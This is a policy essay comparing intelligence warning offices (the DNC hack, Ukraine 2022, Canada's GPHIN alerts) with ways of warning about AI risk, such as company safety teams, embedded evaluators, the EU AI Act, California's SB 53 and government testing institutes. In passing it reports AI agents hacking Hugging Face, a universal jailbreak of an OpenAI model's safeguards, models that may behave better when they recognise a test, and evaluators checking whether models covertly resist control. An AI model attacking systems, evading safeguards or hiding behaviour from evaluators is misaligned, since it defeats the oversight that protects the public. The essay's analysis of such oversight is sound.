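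In the American election case, which went wrong at a different point, Ikani grades the analysis as a full success and the process as a significant failure. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of Russian hackers known as Cozy Bear, and in 2015 it told the US National Security Agency what the hackers were doing. The FBI received the information that summer. In September an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee, one of the hackers' targets, and its switchboard transferred him to the help desk. A committee employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was an FBI agent. The committee did not fully cooperate until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails the next month.

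Of the cases after 2011, the FBI's call to a political party is the best argument for a dedicated warning officer. Euan Davis had wanted warning analysts to check routinely whether everyone had received a warning, and one visit to the party's leaders might have saved months. But the old warning officer dealt with foreign events and senior officials, and might never have become involved in such a call.

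Ikani's grades are one researcher's judgments, based on 23 public records for her three main cases. She did not choose the cases for comparison. Her method would provide more evidence about warning offices if several people graded many cases without knowing which kind of office each government had.

### Ukraine in 2022

The warning about Ukraine is the best evidence for the every-analyst model. The United States had been without a national warning officer for more than a decade, but its agencies warned that Russia could invade in February 2022 and described in detail what later happened. They also said that President Vladimir Putin would decide at the last minute. Ikani counts this as a successful warning because the Biden administration fully accepted it.

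It was also a relatively easy case for line analysts. Russia was a top priority, many specialists followed it, it had already seized Crimea, and an invasion force of more than 150,000 troops is hard to hide. The former officer in The Cipher Brief says that his corporate intelligence team predicted the start of the war to within 24 hours, so the evidence must have been fairly strong by the end. Supporters of warning staffs worry more about faint signs in countries that few people follow.

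The Pentagon's Defense Warning Network, which had its own dedicated staff, was still operating, so the United States was not relying on line analysts alone. The case shows that the agencies could predict a major invasion without a national warning officer, but it does not show that they could have done so without any warning specialists.

The same warning had much less effect in Europe. France and Germany doubted that Russia would invade. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to escape overland. Ikani attributes their doubt partly to the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons two decades earlier, and partly to the fall of Kabul a few months before. A French insider said Europeans thought American intelligence was "prone to political manipulation". A warning officer could not have repaired that reputation in a few weeks.

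American agencies were much less accurate about what would happen after Russia invaded Ukraine. They expected Russia to capture Kyiv quickly and underestimated how well Ukraine would fight. In March 2022 Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this was a bad assessment.

This mistake may have weakened the response to the correct warning. If officials expect a government to fall within days, they have less reason to send it heavy weapons, which might end up in Russian hands. They may also spend more time planning an evacuation than preparing for a long war. Ikani's typology would still allow this to count as a full political success, since leaders accepted the warning and considered their options. But if understanding a threat includes understanding how the war is likely to go, the analysis seems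 to have been only a partial success.

A warning officer might have questioned the prevailing view of Ukraine's army. But warning analysts are supposed to look for dangers that others have missed, and the army's strength was good news for Washington. An analyst who habitually considers the worst case might have been even more likely to expect Kyiv to fall. The misjudgment of Ukraine's army is better evidence for challenging important assumptions of every kind than for restoring the post of warning officer.

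### Canada's outbreak-warning unit

The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) searches news from around the world for signs of disease outbreaks and other health threats. Canada created it in the 1990s, and it gained an international reputation for spotting outbreaks early. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021), its software collected about 7,000 articles a day and discarded about half. Analysts working in nine languages reviewed the rest. The unit had the equivalent of about 11 full-time staff in 2019–20 and cost about 2.8 million Canadian dollars that year.

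GPHIN shared its findings mainly through a daily report and email alerts. The daily report, a list of articles with short summaries, went only to Canadian officials. The alerts, each about a single event that might be serious, also went to more than 500 subscribers abroad, including some at the World Health Organization.

Until 2018 the analysts could issue alerts themselves. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021) found that the Public Health Agency then began to require approval from senior managers, although the review panel dates the change to early 2019. The unit issued between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018, but only one in 2019, about an Ebola-like illness in Uganda, and one in 2020, about a virus spread by tick bites in China.

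Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the unit had still averaged 21 alerts a year, its lowest earlier total, and each alert was independent of the others, the probability of one or none in a year would be about one in 60 million. The approval rule is the most obvious possible cause.

Some senior managers had worried that readers would mistake alerts for the Canadian government's official position. Others thought some alerts were premature or unnecessary. The panel found some managers directly responsible for GPHIN could not say what alerts were for or who received them. Nobody gave the analysts written instructions on how to get an alert approved, and the agency did not tell subscribers that the rule had changed.

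Canada's outbreak warning unit, GPHIN, was still reporting to senior officials when the pandemic began. At 10:30 p.m. on 30 December 2019, the analyst on duty found a report of an unexplained pneumonia outbreak in China. The news went into the next morning's daily report. On 1 January, GPHIN's managers sent a special report to the head of the Public Health Agency of Canada and to the country's chief public health officer, who told other senior officials.

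Two other monitoring systems, BlueDot and ProMED, found the outbreak on the same day. GPHIN's analysts later searched the previous months' articles for signs they had missed and found none. The panel, which interviewed more than 55 people, also saw no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak earlier.

GPHIN never issued an alert about the new virus, even after it had spread outside China and reached Canada. Agency officials told the auditors that the analysts had not proposed one, and that none was needed because other international sources had already shared the news. This may be true, but analysts may stop proposing alerts after a year of seeing almost none go out.

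The missing GPHIN alert could have mattered more abroad than in Canada. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could say whether an earlier alert would have changed how other countries responded (openparliament.ca). The effect was probably small, because other systems had already reported the outbreak.

Canada's more serious failure came after the virus was detected. The agency made five quick assessments of the virus between January and mid-March 2020, and the first four rated its impact as low. The method, still being piloted, could show only the risk at that moment, not how likely the disease was to become a pandemic or what would happen if it did. On 15 March the chief public health officer asked for a higher rating, and the agency raised it to high the next day, when Canada had 401 confirmed cases.

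The Public Health Agency of Canada had placed GPHIN in its emergency preparedness center, with poor links to the people who assessed risk. A warning staff can therefore find a threat on time and still have little influence on its government's assessment of it. The panel recommended connecting GPHIN to risk assessment and keeping alerts as a core function. It also suggested that the agency consider letting GPHIN's manager approve alerts.

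Britain's experience suggests that better links might not have been enough. In 2018 its government gave pandemic influenza an impact score of five out of five, but new infectious diseases only three. According to Ikani, British plans focused too heavily on influenza, which spreads less often through people without symptoms and can be treated with existing antiviral drugs. An early alert about a new virus would have reached officials who were preparing for influenza.

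Canada's GPHIN kept its staff, its budget and its name, but one change in who could approve alerts ended nearly all of them. To judge whether a government has a working warning staff, one therefore needs to know who can stop its warnings, as well as whether the staff exists.

### Why these cases prove little

Large surprises are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to work well. Even if a warning staff raised the share of major threats that an intelligence service correctly predicts from 50 to 70 percent, a researcher would need about 90 threats under each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standards. At Grabo's rate of two real warning crises a decade, that would take about 450 years under each arrangement.

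The table also leaves out threats that analysts correctly dismissed and false alarms that the warning officer raised. If the officer talked officials out of ten false alarms in the 1980s, those cases would not appear. Also missing are some successes, in which leaders acted on the warning and the event never happened.

Governments also tend to reorganize after a failure, which can make almost any reform look good. If an agency has just had an unusually bad few years, partly through bad luck, the next few will probably be better whatever its director does. The American changes of 1975 and 1979 both followed embarrassing surprises. The 2011 closure is harder to explain this way, but its timing also makes its effects hard to judge. The Arab uprisings, which Marchio counts among the events that American agencies struggled to foresee, began in December 2010 and spread through 2011, so it is unclear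 whether to blame the arrangement before the closure or the one after it.

Meanwhile, the threats and the tools for watching them kept changing. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2025) attributes Egypt's success in hiding its intentions in 1973 mainly to a carefully planned deception. In 2022, commercial satellites let newspapers publish pictures of Russian troops near Ukraine. We learn more about deception and satellites from comparing the two cases than about who was responsible for warning.

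The Canadian figures avoid some of these problems because GPHIN used to issue dozens of alerts a year, enough to see a sudden change. But the figures cover only how often the unit warned. To judge whether the change did harm, we would also need to know how many of the earlier alerts were useful and how many events after 2018 warranted an alert.

### The American position in 2026

The United States still appears to have no national warning officer. In his book, published in spring 2026, Marchio dates the end of the formal warning structure to 2011 and calls for a new review of how well prepared the agencies are to warn. He thinks they still need to settle whether warning comes naturally from daily analysis or requires special training and methods.

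ODNI had no warning post left when Gabbard announced cuts there in August 2025. Of those cuts, the loss of the Strategic Futures Group probably matters most for warning, because its staff studied dangers years ahead, which analysts with daily deadlines seldom have time to do.

The Pentagon still has its Defense Warning Network, but that exists to warn military leaders. If the first signs of a serious nonmilitary threat appear in a country that few analysts follow, no official outside the Pentagon seems to have the specific job of noticing them and telling the president.

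## Who should warn about AI risk

Some people who build advanced AI think it could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. A company would probably see the first signs of such a danger, in a test result or the records of a training run, before any government did. AI companies therefore face much the same choice as intelligence services. They can assign warning to a separate team or leave it to the researchers and engineers who build the systems.

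### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has tried both approaches. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, saying it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

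A second team, AGI Readiness, advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could do most human work. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team's members would move to other teams. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

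In both cases the work moved into other teams, which applies the every-analyst model to a company. One advantage is that a safety researcher who joins the group training a new model may notice odd behavior weeks before a separate team would, and may be able to fix it. But that researcher's new manager has a launch date to meet, just as the head of a line office has a daily report to fill. Leike's complaint counts against both models. His separate team could not always get the computers it needed, and he thought the rest of the company was putting products first.

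Superalignment mostly researched how to control future systems, and AGI Readiness mostly gave advice, so neither team was quite a warning staff. The closest equivalent at OpenAI was the Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The next month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes this as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained, as an update in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes.

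Both accounts could be partly true if some staff moved elsewhere and a smaller group kept the name. Canada's GPHIN kept its name, staff and budget while its alerts almost stopped, so whether a Preparedness team's members can get a warning to someone who can delay a launch matters more than whether the team still exists.

That summer OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack and the reorganization were too close together for outsiders to tell whether one affected the other. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such a process can make the every-analyst model more practical, because an engineer who notices something strange knows where to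 report it. But people will use it only if they think reporting is safe.

### Three dismissals

Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The researchers had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

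On 8 October the three researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) put the accusation more strongly, reporting that the researchers said they had lost their jobs for warning about the dangers of AI.

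An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to punish leaks, and some leaks about AI could be dangerous. But most of the researchers' former colleagues probably cannot see the evidence either, so even a justified dismissal could make them more cautious about raising concerns. An engineer considering whether to report a worrying test result has to weigh a small chance of preventing harm against the risk of losing their job.

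The dispute is also about who may receive a warning. People inside a company who think their managers are not listening may want to tell an outside expert who understands the technical details, but the company may regard this as a leak. One possible solution is to give outside experts access under rules that both sides have agreed on.

### Why evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outside testers usually received an AI model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the model could do serious damage during that time. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model, and outsiders cannot learn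 this by testing the model alone. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development than the stage at which testers used to receive a model.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had already tried a deeper review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' written reasoning.

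In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the terms that October. Six METR staff would have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company gave up any right to block METR's reports, but it could require METR to remove certain information, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR could say publicly whether it thought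 each redaction was justified.

METR published its first big report under this deeper access on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company that uses AI to build better AI could improve its models faster than its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on the report full-time from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

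The public saw this estimate without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much broader scope than the categories in its October announcement. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe how much the redactions mattered.

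*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a companion paper, comes closest to showing what an outside warner can add. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The paper describes a private version in which the company was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

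METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Both organizations had read the same evidence, and they disagreed partly about wording. The problem is familiar in intelligence, where Grabo worried about warnings that were technically accurate but left a busy reader reassured. METR had no forecast to defend and no product to sell, so it could more easily say that the threshold might already have been crossed. However, its review appeared almost four months after the date of the models it discussed. If AI research is moving at twice its earlier pace, an outside warner needs to publish much sooner.

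### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations and gave each a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for doing well. It may later test the systems that monitor the models. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor training.

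Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the lab's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

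| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on what it can publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can remove agreed kinds of information but cannot block a report | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Mowshowitz |
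| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results on models that only OpenAI uses | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix what they find before it is published. This is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, since publishing it early would help them. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's whole approach is unsafe, because the company may not be able to fix that in a few weeks.

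The rules about conversations may matter more than the rules about documents. Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

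The engineer may also have trouble reaching Apollo. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thought interviews were important because employees "tell you what you're missing."

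OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the list. But an engineer who wants to raise a concern quietly may not want an evaluator to ask the company's permission first.

Under its agreement, Transluce cannot publish what it learns about internal-only models, which may be the most dangerous ones. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to that committee. A warning could therefore get past the managers responsible for the product, even if the public never hears of it.

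### Whether outside evaluators are independent enough

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's program and thought the four organizations were good choices, but judged that the program did not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work for OpenAI.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) was much harsher and answered its title question with a flat no. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. He also objected that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

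Gyges wrote in September, before METR questioned Anthropic's wording about the threshold. METR's challenge is some evidence that the evaluators were willing to contradict the company, at least on a point that did not require it to stop anything. It does not address his objection about authority. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners when it dislikes their conclusions.

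Social ties could also lead evaluators to share a company's assumptions, which would make them less useful as an independent check. But people with no connection to the field would have trouble understanding what they were evaluating. Anthropic asks for both expertise and independence, which are hard to combine because so few people have the expertise.

Even good access does not guarantee influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little effect on decisions about developing AI. In 1990, Charles Allen delivered his warning of war to the White House in person and still did not convince officials there.

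### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives a scientific panel a legal role close to that of a warning officer. Article 68 requires the panel's experts to be independent of AI developers. Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most general and capable models. The panel can do this when it has reason to suspect that such a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal test for the stricter rules on "systemic risk". The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

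After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and ultimately require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. No intelligence warning staff has ever had a comparable way for its warnings to lead to orders. But the Commission can also choose not to act on an alert.

The panel's experts may also lack the evidence they need, because they work outside the companies and might first learn of a danger from a published paper or a news report. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf, but it needs to know enough to ask. American warning officers had the same problem, because they could not request reports they did not know existed.

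California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

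Most of the incidents on the law's list involve harm that has already happened, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. An attack by AI agents on another company's computers might not qualify if nobody was hurt. One item is closer to a warning, since it requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

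The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The summaries could give strategic warning, since one might describe a growing danger months before an incident. But each company writes its own, and METR's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a lot can depend on whether a summary describes a figure as less than two or roughly two.

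SB 53 also has special whistleblower protections, but they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. The largest developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and tell them each month what has happened to their report.

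The law therefore protects something like a warning staff better than it protects other employees. An engineer on a product team who discovers a dangerous behavior would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, and building a dangerous model is not always illegal. A company that moves safety work into ordinary teams and makes it everybody's job may leave it unclear which employees the law protects.

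SB 53 also lists only a few kinds of people an employee may tell. Outside safety organizations are not among them, so the law would probably not protect a researcher who shared confidential information with one, even for a good reason.

### Government institutes and task forces

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced models for serious risks, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both have depended largely on companies' willingness to let them test models before release.

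Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes AISI's testing of an OpenAI model in April 2026. AISI found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release the model publicly with safeguards meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around those safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify the final version before the release.

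The warning partly succeeded. AISI had the skill to find the flaw and told the company in time, and the company responded. But nobody in government could check whether the response had worked, and OpenAI was free to release the model either way. Transformer complained that companies were not obliged to listen to AISI, CAISI or other testers. AISI was like a warning officer who can start a report but cannot make a line office investigate.

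A new director can quickly change such an office. The Commerce Department had reportedly chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but changed its mind while he was being hired. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, reportedly got the job instead. Fall may do the job well, but people inside AI companies may be more willing to confide in an office if they know who will be running it in a year.

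On 4 October 2026, the Washington Examiner reported, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton's office abolished the national warning post in 2011. The office is well placed to follow foreign AI programs and to reach the president, but American intelligence agencies exist mainly to watch foreign countries and face legal limits on collecting information about Americans. Several of the leading AI developers are American companies. A task force also has no permanent place in law, so the next president could drop it without asking Congress.

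None of these bodies exists solely to look for AI dangers that others are missing and tell leaders about them. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed something closer to this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Companies, researchers and others who found evidence of a dangerous capability would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass the important reports to whoever could prepare a defense. For example, if a new model was unusually good at finding flaws in power station software, the coordinator could alert the people who protect the grid before the model's release.

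This would make somebody clearly responsible for the step between a laboratory's test result and a government's response. But the coordinator would still depend on other people to notice the danger and report it. Clarke and Eddy propose a small warning office near the president, which could look for threats itself. To do that for AI, it would need a legal right to see what companies know.

### How the arrangements compare

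Deciding who should warn about AI risk raises the same questions that divide supporters and opponents of intelligence warning staffs: whether the warners can recognize the danger, are clearly responsible for warning about it, can reach someone with the power to act, and will still be there in a few years.

| Arrangement | Ability | Responsibility | Access to decision-makers | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
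| Researchers and engineers who build the models | See problems first | Shared, and competes with launch dates | Through their managers | The teams last, but individuals risk their jobs |
| A company's dedicated safety team | Strong | Clear | Depends on the company's leaders | The company can reorganize it at any time |
| Outside evaluators inside a company | Strong, within agreed limits | Mostly the agreed questions | Company leaders, sometimes the board, and the public after redactions | The company can end or decline to renew the agreement |
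| EU scientific panel | Expert, but dependent on others for private facts | Clear power to alert | The AI Office, which can demand action | Protected by law |
| California's reporting rules | Rely on the company's own judgment | Clear legal duty, often after the harm | A state emergency office | Protected by law |
| AISI and CAISI | Strong on the models they receive | Testing more than warning | Governments and the developers | Depend on ministers and budgets |

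The arrangements that give the best view of the danger are generally the easiest for a company to shut down, while the two based on law depend on what other people choose to disclose. A law could combine these approaches by requiring each leading developer to admit evaluators, letting the evaluators send an unredacted warning to a public authority, and preventing the company from removing the evaluators without that authority's consent. The government could then see the evidence that the company had kept from its competitors.

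Such a law would increase the risk of theft, because more people would know valuable secrets. Employees might also speak less freely to an evaluator who reports to a regulator, and a government could misuse its access to favor one company over another. These are stronger reasons to limit who receives the unredacted warning than to let the company alone decide.

### Where the comparison with intelligence fails

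The biggest difference is that an AI company can be both the source of the danger and the employer of the person warning about it. Charles Allen had a difficult time warning about Saddam Hussein in 1990, but his employer was not the source of the threat. An employee who warns that a new model is unsafe is asking the company to delay a product and perhaps fall behind its rivals. Outside evaluators have a milder form of this problem, because they need the company's cooperation for their next assessment.

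If an AI company's leaders believe a warning about their own model, they can act on it more directly than most of the officials whom intelligence services have tried to warn. They can stop a training run or restrict the model the same day, without having to persuade an ally or move an aircraft carrier. Officials in Washington, by contrast, could not order the Iraqi army to turn around. It is less clear what a government should do when the model belongs to a company in another country.

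Evidence about AI risk is also more private than evidence of a military buildup. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, newspapers could publish satellite pictures of the troops. People outside an AI company have no similar way to observe a training run, and because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, even careful readers had to take much of it on trust. Officials therefore have to rely even more on an evaluator's track record.

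An AI system can be dangerous without a hostile state being involved, so there may be no enemy leader whose intentions an analyst can study. A model could cause harm because its training rewarded the wrong behavior, or because a criminal used it. Indicator lists are therefore hard to apply to AI, and companies instead use thresholds, such as a certain level of hacking skill. Grabo's presumption of surprise may still be useful, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterward. Evaluators who find nothing wrong therefore have to ask whether the model was hiding a problem.

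AI incidents are much more common than wars, and OpenAI disclosed six in a single announcement. If companies had to record who first noticed each incident, whom that person told and how long the response took, researchers could begin to measure whether dedicated teams, ordinary engineers or outside evaluators warn earliest. Small incidents may not predict who would spot a catastrophe, but records of them would provide better evidence on this question than intelligence services have had.
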